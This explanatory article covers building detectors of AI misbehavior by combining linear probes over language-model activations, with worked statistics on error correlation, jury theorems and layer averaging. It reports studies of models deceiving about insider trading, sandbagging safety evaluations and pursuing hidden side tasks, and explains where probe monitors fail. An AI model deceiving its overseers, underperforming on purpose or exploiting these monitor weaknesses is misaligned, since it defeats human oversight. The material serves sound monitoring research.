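# Combining many weak internal signals into a dependable detector of AI misbehavior

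## What a probe is and why one is often not enough

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text and turns them into a score for some unwanted behavior, such as lying, sabotaging a task or helping with a dangerous request. Fitting a probe does not change the model. Developers want probes because a model's visible output can look harmless when the computation behind it is not, and because a probe takes very little compute compared with a second language model that rereads the whole transcript. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits a Google team with adding probes to live deployments of the company's Gemini models.

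A single probe often makes too many mistakes to act on, or works in one setting and fails in another. Builders therefore merge several signals (individual scores) into a combined detector, which produces one score and one decision about whether to raise an alarm. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on what is wrong with the individual signals.

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector: the output of an attention step, which draws on that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for token t at layer l roughly as

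h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + network(t, l)

The vector h(t, l) is the activation of token t at layer l. Llama-3.3-70B, the open Meta model used in much of the early work on deception, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers. A 200-token reply therefore produces 16,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers. A basic probe reads one activation at a time. Each layer only adds to the previous layer's output, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same information.

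### Fitting a linear probe

The researcher starts from labelled texts. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides a well-known method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses it and gives an example. Two copies of a short conversation differ only in the opening instruction, which tells the assistant that it is honest in one copy and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact. The reply breaks off after "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so it could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the reply's words are identical in both copies, any difference in its activations must come from the instruction.

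The researcher runs both copies through the model, stores the activations of the reply's tokens at one chosen layer, and rescales each number to zero mean and unit variance. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector w and an offset b, which give every activation h a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The function 1/(1 + e^−score) converts the score into an estimated probability of deception. Fitting chooses the w and b that make the true labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because Bajwa and Poesio had only 306 facts and thousands of weights to fit, so many different weight vectors can separate the training texts perfectly. Some of these will track an accident of the data instead of deception.

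Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The probe gives one score per token, and the simplest way to score a whole reply is to average its tokens' scores.

### Three ways to measure a probe

Suppose five harmless replies score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five deceptive ones score 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. (The numbers are invented.)

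AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. The five deceptive and five harmless replies make 25 pairs. The deceptive reply at 3.5 scores above three of the harmless ones, the one at 4.5 scores above four, and the other three score above all five. The deceptive reply therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

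An alarm also needs a threshold. A threshold of 4.2 flags one in five harmless replies, a false-positive rate of 20%, and four of the five deceptive replies, a recall of 80%. Raising the threshold to 5.2 eliminates the false alarms but lowers recall to 60%.

The separation, written d′, is the distance between the two class means in units of standard deviation. The means are 3 and 5.5, and the standard deviation within each class is about 1.41, so d′ is about 1.77. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.89, close to the 0.88 from counting pairs.

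The same bell curves show why a good AUROC can be misleading. A 20% false alarm rate is too high for a monitor that screens large volumes of ordinary traffic. If the threshold is set to give 1% false alarms, a probe with a d′ of 1.77 catches only about 29% of the deceptive replies. Catching 95% at the same false alarm rate requires a d′ of almost 4, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.997.

### The 2025 starting point

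Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes on two datasets: the pairs with contrasting instructions, and replies to simple roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B behaved deceptively. In one group, the model plays a trader that has used inside information. It must decide whether to report this honestly, or is asked later to confirm that it did not do it. In another group, called sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. In a separate roleplaying set, the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

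The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the evaluation sets. With the threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers judged this performance promising but too weak for a robust defence.

The recall figures need some care. The 1% false positive rate was measured on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so it does not show how often the probe would fire on an honest trader discussing inside information. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published recall only by copying an apparent error in how the released code calibrates the threshold. When they corrected it, recall on the roleplaying set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The labels are also open to argument. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025)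 consider it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone in the sense that matters for safety.

Later work found probes of this kind fragile outside their training setting. Bajwa and Poesio repeated the method on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their logistic-regression probe, averaged over tokens, had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs but 0.706 on the roleplaying set, where the 70B version had reached 0.964. They guess that model size explains the gap.

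### Three senses of "weak"

A probe can point the right way in every setting but give such noisy scores that the classes overlap, as in the invented example. Such noise probably causes many of the errors in a test by Cooney and colleagues. They asked 31 open models trivia questions under 64 system prompts that induce lying for various motives and 64 that induce honesty. A single-layer probe built with the Apollo recipe reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm) of 0.84. On GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models in the set, the best single-layer probe reached only 0.91 despite heavy tuning. These totals don't show how many errors come from scatter and how many from systematic misses, and some of the labels may be wrong.

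Combining probes helps most directly by reducing scatter in the scores. If two probes err on different cases, averaging their scores cancels some of the scatter and keeps what the scores have in common, so the two classes overlap less.

Other probes work well only in some settings. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of true and false statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true one breaks the expectation. Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC in its own domain. Probes for the five statement types transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. The probe trained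 on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round. Averaging that probe with the others at equal weight could easily make the combined detector worse.

Yet one probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best specialist. Combining training data or signals therefore fixes this weakness, but only if they cover the setting in question. That is hard to ensure for misbehavior nobody has seen yet, and Ying and colleagues warn that coverage is never guaranteed.

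The third weakness is that a probe can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues studied probes that flag harmful prompts and report over 98% accuracy on data like the training data. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless rewrites. They also flagged 40 to 80% of innocent questions that used alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, which suggests that the activations had contributed little.

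Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues describe a similar failure in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detector reads text embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) instead of activations. It had learned to tell the models apart, so it caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mix of models, but 2% when both came from the same model.

Adding more probes of the same kind does little to correct a learned shortcut. Probes trained on the same prompts, one at each layer, are each liable to pick up the same trigger words, so averaging their scores reduces random variation but keeps the shared error. Correcting it requires different training data or a signal that does not depend on the shortcut.

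In practice the types mix, and a builder cannot tell from a low score on new data which one they have. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows a useful way to check. The original probe, trained on roleplaying with Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.874 on the trader's later denial, 0.706 on the trader's report and 0.606 on sandbagging. New probes trained directly on each target set, using a reduced version of the same activations, scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the relevant information. The original probe had instead relied largely on surface features such as explicit denials. If the new probes had also failed, a different layer or a different kind of signal would have been the better place to look.

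### Where more signals come from

The nearest source of additional signals is the model's other layers. Bajwa and Poesio found deception easiest to read at layer 12 of 32, sycophancy at layer 19 and high-stakes situations at layer 20, so no single layer suits every target.

The best tokens to probe also vary by task. In the same study, last-token probes did best for sycophancy, where the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word. In high-stakes conversations, the evidence was spread over the whole text, and averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the better last-token probe. A monitor can also create a useful token by appending a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and probing the answer.

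A third source is the choice of direction. Different training sets and fitting methods yield different weight vectors at the same layer. Other techniques extract features, which are directions that represent recognisable concepts, without labels for misbehavior. A detector for several kinds of misbehavior will probably need more than one direction. For example, a lie detector scores only assertions, as Anthropic notes, but a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

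Finally, there are text monitors, separate language models that judge the conversation or the actions without access to activations. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, a monitor that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the Apollo-type probe fell to 0.52, near chance. The comparison favors the monitor because the researchers included only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

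The benefit of extra signals varies from model to model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained several probe designs on a dataset of 163,016 transcripts and tested them on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent pursues a hidden side task during ordinary work. Their best result was an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor given only the agent's actions. On the large model Kimi K3, averaging linear probes from several layers scored 0.89, while probes that used many layers and tokens at once scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

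A builder can start by trying signals from different layers and tokens, which take almost no extra computation because the model already computes them for every reply. New directions can come next, since they usually require new labelled data or another round of feature extraction. A text monitor requires running a second model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate takes orders of magnitude more compute than a probe, so it makes sense to add one only after finding where the other signals fall short. Before adding any signal, the builder has to check whether it fails on the same cases as those already in use. The builder sets the alarm threshold last, because each new signal or change of weights shifts the scores.

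## How much combining can gain, and how shared errors cap it

Averaging several signals reduces the scatter in their scores. The size of the reduction depends on the number of signals and how strongly their errors are correlated. The correlation often matters more, because even a moderate correlation keeps the gain small, however many similar signals are averaged.

### The gain from averaging

We consider K equally good signals, each rescaled so that its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, bad or harmless. For each signal, the mean score of the bad cases is then d′ higher than that of the harmless cases. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two signals' scores among cases of the same class. For now, we assume ρ is zero or positive and the same for every pair of signals.

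Each signal's error then splits into a part that all K signals share, with variance ρ, and a private part, with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging does not change the distance between the class means, because every signal has the same distance d′. It does not change the shared error either, because every signal contains all of it. Only the private errors cancel, and the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)/K. The variance of the averaged score is therefore

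ρ + (1 − ρ)/K = (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

Dividing d′ by the square root of this variance gives the separation of the combined detector:

combined d′ = d′ · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

If the signals' errors are uncorrelated, combining K signals increases the separation by a factor of √K, so four signals double it. If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the signals are copies of one another and combining them doesn't help. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, adding signals averages out the errors unique to each one but not the error they share, so the combined separation approaches but never exceeds d′/√ρ, where d′ is the separation of a single signal.

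The quantity under the root, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), is the effective number of signals, meaning the number of independent signals that would give the same separation. It cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, five signals are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and infinitely many are equivalent to 3.3. Survey statisticians call the same expression the Kish effective sample size. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for sources whose errors are jointly normal and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

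If some pairs of signals are more correlated than others, the formula still holds for a plain average, with ρ as the mean correlation over all pairs. The ceiling then applies only while new signals leave that mean unchanged, and a signal from a different source can lower the mean.

Unequal strengths change the result too. In hearing research, a listener may have to detect a sound whose components arrive in several partly correlated channels. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, recast this as a group of detectors pooling their observations. They showed how the performance of an ideal group depends on the number of detectors, the correlation between their observations and the spread of their individual sensitivities. For bell-curve scores with one common correlation, the best possible weighted sum has

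(combined d′)² = K·m²/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) + K·v/(1 − ρ)

where m is the mean of the individual separations and v is their variance. When all signals are equally good, v is zero and the formula for the plain average returns. When they differ, the second term can lift the group above the ceiling, though only with well-chosen weights, some of which may be negative.

### Ten weak signals

Suppose each signal has a d′ of 1 and its scores follow bell curves. Each signal alone then has an AUROC of 0.76 and catches 9% of the bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the result of averaging ten such signals, and the limit as more are added.

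| Error correlation | Effective number of signals | Combined d′ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Limit of AUROC | Limit of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 80% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 49% | 0.99 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.64 | 0.88 | 25% | 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 14% | 0.82 | 15% |

AUROC overstates these gains. At a correlation of 0.3, combining ten signals raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88, halving the distance to a perfect score, but the detector still misses three of every four bad cases at the strict threshold. AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where a monitor of ordinary traffic has to operate, contributes at most 0.01 to it.

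Lowering the correlation can raise recall more than adding signals. Reducing ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 in the ten-signal detector raises recall from 25% to 33%, while adding unlimited signals at ρ = 0.3 would raise it to only 31%.

The ceiling also determines which targets are reachable. Catching 95% of bad cases at 1% false positives takes a combined d′ of about 3.97. Sixteen independent signals, each with a d′ of 1, would be enough. If the signals have a correlation ρ of 0.05, it takes 71, and above about 0.063 no number is enough. Averaging equally good signals can reach this target only if ρ is below (d′/3.97)². This limit is higher for stronger signals, at about 0.2 when each has a d′ of 1.77.

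### Measuring the correlation within each class

Two good detectors agree on most cases because both are right, and ρ must exclude this harmless agreement. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives a medical example of this kind of agreement. Flu causes both sore throats and fevers, so the two symptoms are correlated across all patients. In the paper's simple model, however, a doctor who already knows whether a patient has flu learns nothing more about fever from a sore throat.

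The size of the mistake is easy to calculate. In a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, the correlation over all cases is

(ρ + d′²/4) / (1 + d′²/4)

For two signals with a d′ of 2 and independent errors, this comes to 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula would give ten such signals the value of only 1.8 independent signals, when they are worth ten, and the error grows as the signals get better.

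Real traffic creates the opposite problem. If one case in a thousand is bad, the correlation between signals over all cases is almost the same as their correlation over the harmless ones, so it gives almost no information about whether the signals miss the same bad cases.

The signals' errors can correlate differently among harmless and bad cases, and at a strict threshold the correlation among harmless cases matters more. If the errors of the ten signals with a d′ of 1 correlate at 0.3 among harmless cases and 0.6 among bad ones, recall at 1% false positives is 30%. Swapping the two values lowers recall to 8%, slightly worse than a single signal, even though the average correlation stays the same. This happens because shared errors among harmless cases produce more extreme scores in that class, so the builder has to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 1%.

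### Votes instead of scores

The oldest result on combining weak judgments comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and errs independently of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority's chance of being right then increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

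A signal with a d′ of 1 and a threshold halfway between the class means is right 69% of the time. A majority vote of eleven independent signals like this is right 91% of the time. Averaging the eleven scores and then applying one threshold is more accurate, at 95%, because a vote discards how far each score is from its threshold.

Voting does much worse when each signal already has a strict threshold. Condorcet's reasoning holds for both bad and harmless cases only if each voter is right more than half the time on each. An alarm with a 1% false-positive rate and 9% recall fails this condition on bad cases. A majority vote of eleven such alarms would catch about 0.02% of bad cases, though it would also raise almost no false alarms. Averaging the scores behind those alarms catches 84% at a 1% false-positive rate. Builders should therefore combine scores before setting a threshold.

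Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that voters are not necessarily independent just because they do not influence one another. Shared evidence, concepts and working conditions all make their votes correlated. Probes that read the same reply and learned from the same training prompts have correlated outputs for the same reason, even though no probe affects another.

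*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much accuracy a panel of language models loses to shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their answers were scored against the majority vote of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error patterns.

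Kohli's correlation is between right-or-wrong verdicts, which usually correlate less than the scores they are based on. If two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.6 within a class, and each score's threshold splits that class in half, the verdicts correlate at 0.41. A builder who plans to average scores should therefore measure the correlation between the scores.

Theorists disagree about how correlation affects the accuracy of a very large group because they model its source differently. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) belongs to a line of work in which, as Dietrich and List describe it, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the votes are not too highly correlated. In these models, more correlation mostly slows the approach to that limit.

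Dietrich and List derive a lower ceiling on accuracy by assuming that all jurors see the same evidence. The jurors misread it independently, and a large enough jury averages those misreadings away. But when the evidence itself points to the wrong verdict, a large jury follows it, so majority accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If it misleads in 10% of cases, no jury can do better than 90% in the long run. When probes all read the same layer, that layer's activations are the shared evidence.

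The correlation alone does not determine which limit applies. For example, two panels might each have judges who err independently within each type of case. In panel A, each judge is right 60% of the time on half the cases and 90% of the time on the other half. In panel B, each is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the cases and 30% of the time on the rest. In both panels, each judge is right 75% of the time overall and the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.12, so the effective number is the same. But as the panels grow, the accuracy of A's majority approaches 100%, while that of B's approaches only 90% because its majority becomes reliably wrong on the remaining tenth.

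In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) experimented with panels of language-model judges. Their main panel of ten had a mean error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5, but they stress that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When failures are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less accurate.

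The accuracy of the individual judges also matters. On 400 test pairs, a majority vote of three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, though their effective number was only 1.4. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had an effective number of 3.8, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. Individually, the three frontier models were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 78% for members of the mixed panel.

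Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, put strength and correlation into a single bound. A random forest lets many randomised decision trees vote. With two classes, its strength s is 2p − 1, where p is the average chance that a tree is right, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between two trees' being right. The error of a large forest then satisfies

error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s²

The proof uses the margin, the share of trees that vote correctly minus the share that vote wrongly. The forest errs when the margin is below zero. Across cases, the margin has mean s and variance at most ρ̄(1 − s²), so Chebyshev's inequality limits how often it can fall below zero, which is s below its mean.

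Breiman expected the bound to be loose, and it is for the invented panels. Both have a strength of 0.5, so the bound allows an error of 36%, while the true limits are 0% and 10%. Breiman recommended the ratio ρ̄/s² as a guide to how a forest works, where smaller is better. The ceiling for averaged scores contains a similar ratio, since the square of the combined d′ cannot exceed d′²/ρ. Doubling every signal's d′ raises that ceiling as much as cutting the correlation to a quarter.

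### Disagreement and shared bias

For predictions on a numerical scale there is an exact account of what averaging gains. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that

error of the average = average error of the members − disagreement

Error here means squared error, and disagreement is the mean squared distance of the members' predictions from their average. Suppose two probes read a deceptive reply and estimate the probability of deception as 0.9 and 0.5, where the right answer is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average prediction is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09. The difference of 0.04 equals the disagreement, since each prediction is 0.2 from the average and 0.2 squared is 0.04.

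Disagreement cannot be negative, so the average never performs worse than its members do on average. It can still perform worse than the best member, as it does here. The identity requires positive weights that sum to one.

A builder can measure disagreement between probes without labels, but Krogh and Vedelsby caution that low disagreement does not imply low error. If both probes gave the deceptive reply a probability of 0.2, their disagreement would be zero, and their average would have the same squared error as each probe alone, 0.64.

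Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the idea to many other ways of measuring error. Leaving aside noise in the labels, their result is

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias measures how far a model's typical prediction, across the training sets it might have had, is from the best possible prediction. Variance measures how much the model's prediction changes from one training set to another. Diversity is the expected disagreement among an ensemble's members.

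In one experiment, researchers averaged growing numbers of regression trees, each trained on a different random sample of housing data. Average bias and average variance stayed constant as the number of trees rose, so the whole improvement came from increased diversity.

When the members are models of the same kind, diversity cannot exceed the average variance, so averaging them can at most remove the variance and leaves all of the bias. Models of different kinds can have different biases, which partly cancel, so the bias of their average is lower than their average bias.

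The decomposition requires a combining rule that matches the loss. For squared error, the rule is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, the loss that logistic-regression probes minimise, it means averaging the raw scores before converting them to probabilities.

No equivalent exists for right-or-wrong accuracy. Wood and colleagues proved that the effect of disagreement on this measure must depend on the true label, and the combination can do worse than its average member. On the difficult tenth of panel B's cases, for example, a single judge is right 30% of the time, while a majority vote of eleven judges is right only 8% of the time.

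A bias harms a detector when it affects only some cases. If it shifts every score by the same amount, moving the threshold cancels it. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested often flagged innocent questions that contained alarming words. Suppose that ten probes, each with a d′ of 1, all score such questions one unit too high, which gives them the same average score as bad cases, and that the probes' remaining errors are independent. With a threshold halfway between the class means, one probe flags 69% of these innocent questions, and the average of ten flags 94%. On other harmless text, false alarms fall from 31% to 6%. A test set with few alarming words would therefore show a clear improvement, even though the detector got worse on innocent questions that contain such words.

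If innocent questions with alarming words make up 5% of harmless traffic, the ten-probe average catches about 20% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 80% without the bias. Adding more probes does not help, because keeping false alarms at 1% requires a threshold that excludes four-fifths of these innocent questions, and that threshold also excludes four-fifths of the bad cases.

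This is hard to foresee from the correlation formula. The bias produces an error correlation of only 0.05 among harmless cases, and at that correlation the formula predicts a recall of around 60%. The prediction fails because the shared error is zero for most harmless texts and large for a few, rather than following a bell curve.

Signals that do not share the probes' bias improve recall. If the builder replaces five of the ten probes with equally good signals that do not respond to the alarming words, recall rises from 20% to 68%.

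## Combining probes from several layers

Adding probes at other layers takes little extra compute, but their inputs come from the same text and contain overlapping information, so the gain depends on how much the probes' errors differ. It also depends on the accuracy of the single-layer probe the builder would otherwise have used.

### Why the best layer varies

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) fitted a logistic-regression probe at every layer of three models to tell factual answers from hallucinated (made-up) ones in three datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the 32 layers was 12, 13 or 14, depending on the dataset. In Mistral-7B it was 14 or 16, and in Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers, it was 18 in all three. A layer number copied from one model will therefore often not be the best for another. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and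 dataset, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and the last layer 0.918.

The usual explanation for why combining layers helps is that a model computes different things at different depths. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) cites studies that found grammatical patterns in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. A probe for false statements can work only at layers after the model has retrieved the relevant fact. The last layers prepare the next-token prediction, which may make the fact harder to read.

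### What neighbouring layers share

The activation at layer 20 is the activation at layer 16 plus the updates that layers 17 to 20 add. If a word happens to raise a probe's score at layer 16, that effect is still present at layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it.

A toy model illustrates the overlap. Suppose a probe uses the same weight vector at every layer, and each layer adds an independent random error of the same size to the probe's score. The errors at layers k and l, with k < l, then have a correlation of √(k/l), which is 0.89 for layers 16 and 20. Averaging the scores from layers 16 to 20 would be equivalent to having only 1.04 independent signals, and averaging six layers spread between layers 10 and 29 would be equivalent to having 1.2.

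Real updates are neither independent nor equal in size, but other evidence also points to a large overlap. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) find that language models' prediction loss falls in inverse proportion to their depth. They think this is probably because many layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy after researchers deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent ones.

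### Directions rotate with depth

The toy model is wrong in one important respect, because the direction that best separates two classes changes from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks 17 types of concept through models of 29 architectures. For each concept, it measures the cosine between the direction at the layer where the concept starts to form and the direction at the layer where it has finished forming. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across 493 pairs of concept and model, the mean cosine was 0.285, and in 91.5% of pairs it was below 0.5.

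A builder should fit a separate probe at each layer and average the scores, never the weight vectors. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) makes the same point about steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Steering vectors from different layers are nearly perpendicular, so averaging them destroys the relationships between them. One exception was a direction built from risk-taking personas, which kept a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

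Probes from two layers can have perpendicular directions and still make the same errors. Suppose a layer only rotates every activation. The best probe after the rotation is the old probe rotated in the same way, and it gives every text the same score as before. The two weight vectors could therefore be perpendicular while the probes' errors have a correlation of 1. To learn whether two layers complement each other, a builder has to correlate their probes' scores within each class.

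### Averaging, concatenation and attention

The simplest procedure fits one probe per layer and averages the resulting probabilities. For K chosen layers,

combined score = (1/K) · Σ σ(w_l·h_l + b_l)

where h_l is the activation at layer l, w_l and b_l are that layer's own weights and offset, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Hollinsworth and colleagues add a safeguard that needs no test data: they drop any layer whose training loss stays at 0.6 or above, where a constant guess on their balanced data would score 0.69. None of the six layers in their final linear probes failed this check.

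Concatenation joins the K activations end to end and fits one linear probe to the long vector:

score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_K·h_K + b

Averaging the raw scores of separate linear probes is a special case of this formula, in which each w_l is the separately fitted vector divided by K. Fitting all the weights together can also set a layer's weights to zero or subtract one layer's score from another's, but it requires estimating K times as many weights at once.

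An attention mechanism lets the weight of each layer depend on the text. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues introduced such a probe, CLAP, in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. It takes the activations of a response's last token at every layer, shrinks each to 128 numbers with a learned projection, and treats the results as a sequence. One or two attention blocks then combine information from all the layers into an extra learned vector at the start of the sequence, which is the input to a linear classifier.

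On five models and three question-answering tasks, CLAP raised the mean AUROC by 0.001 to 0.025 over a linear probe when the researchers trained and tested both on each model's most likely answers. But the linear probe read only the last layer, which was the weakest of the single-layer choices that Lee and colleagues compared, so some of CLAP's gain may come from access to better layers. Suresh and colleagues also compared CLAP with probes at other layers and report significant gains on prompts outside the training domains, where a layer chosen on the training data may no longer be the best.

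Meyoyan and Del Corro combine tokens and layers in two stages. Stage one condenses each layer's token activations into a single summary vector v_l. Stage two combines the summaries, and in its cheaper learned version, a scoring gate, the formulas are

s_l = tanh(u·v_l)

α_l = e^(s_l) / Σ e^(s_j)

v = Σ α_l·v_l

Here u is a learned vector, α_l is layer l's share of the attention, and a linear classifier takes v as input. For a model with L layers and d-dimensional activations, the gates for both stages need (L + 2)·d weights, or about 92,000 for the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B.

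The formulas limit this gate in two ways. The tanh function keeps every s_l between −1 and 1, so no layer can receive more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. With 29 summaries (28 layers plus the model's input vectors), one layer's share can't exceed 21%, so the gate can favour a good layer but can't use it alone. The gate also adds the summaries together before classifying them, so one weight vector has to serve every layer even though the useful direction rotates from layer to layer.

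A larger version replaces the gates with self-attention, which compares the vectors in each stage and transforms them before combining them. Because each layer has its own module in stage one, this version could in principle map the rotated directions onto a common one. On ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real user prompts with toxicity labels, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and the share of alarms that are correct) was 73.5% for simple pooling, 80.5% for the gate and 84.5% for self-attention. Two larger models gave the same ranking. However, the three methods differ in how they combine tokens as well as layers, and the self-attention version has about 35 million weights, so these comparisons do not show how much the layers contribute.

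### When extra layers add almost nothing

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of layer combinations. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on four-fifths of the training data and tests it on the rest. It keeps the five best layers, retrains a probe on each using all the training data, and averages the five probes' probabilities. The table shows the mean AUROC over the three models and three datasets.

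| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the five best layers (LayerMix) | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Average of five layers chosen for diversity | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Three layers, concatenated | 0.870 |

Averaging the five best layers gained 0.002 over the best single layer. If the five were equally good, a gain this small would imply an error correlation of about 0.97. If the other four were somewhat weaker than the best, the correlation would be lower, but probably still above 0.9. A high correlation is to be expected because the selected layers were mostly neighbours.

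Choosing layers for diversity instead gave a worse result, as did including every layer. Less similar layers help only if they are also accurate enough, and a plain average gives a poor layer the same weight as a good one.

The poor result for concatenation is more puzzling, since a concatenated probe could match a probe on any one of its layers by setting the weights for the other layers to zero. The three layers came from the early, middle and late parts of the model, and the middle layer alone reached 0.941. The concatenated probe's fall to 0.870 therefore looks like a failure to estimate its weights well. It had around 12,000 weights, while two of the three datasets had fewer than 6,000 examples.

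CLAP's score also needs a caveat, because its designers built it for answers that the model generates itself, whereas Lee and colleagues supplied ready-made factual and hallucinated answers. The same difference limits what we can expect from LayerMix. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction separating the two kinds of ready-made answer scored 0.477 on answers the model had generated, which is no better than chance.

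LayerMix is useful in practice because the builder does not have to know the best layer in advance. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, it matched or slightly exceeded the best single layer chosen in hindsight in nearly every test. However, cross-validation could also pick one good layer without hindsight, so a fair comparison for LayerMix is the top-ranked layer from the same procedure. The hindsight result suggests that this layer would perform nearly as well as LayerMix.

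### When the reported gains are large

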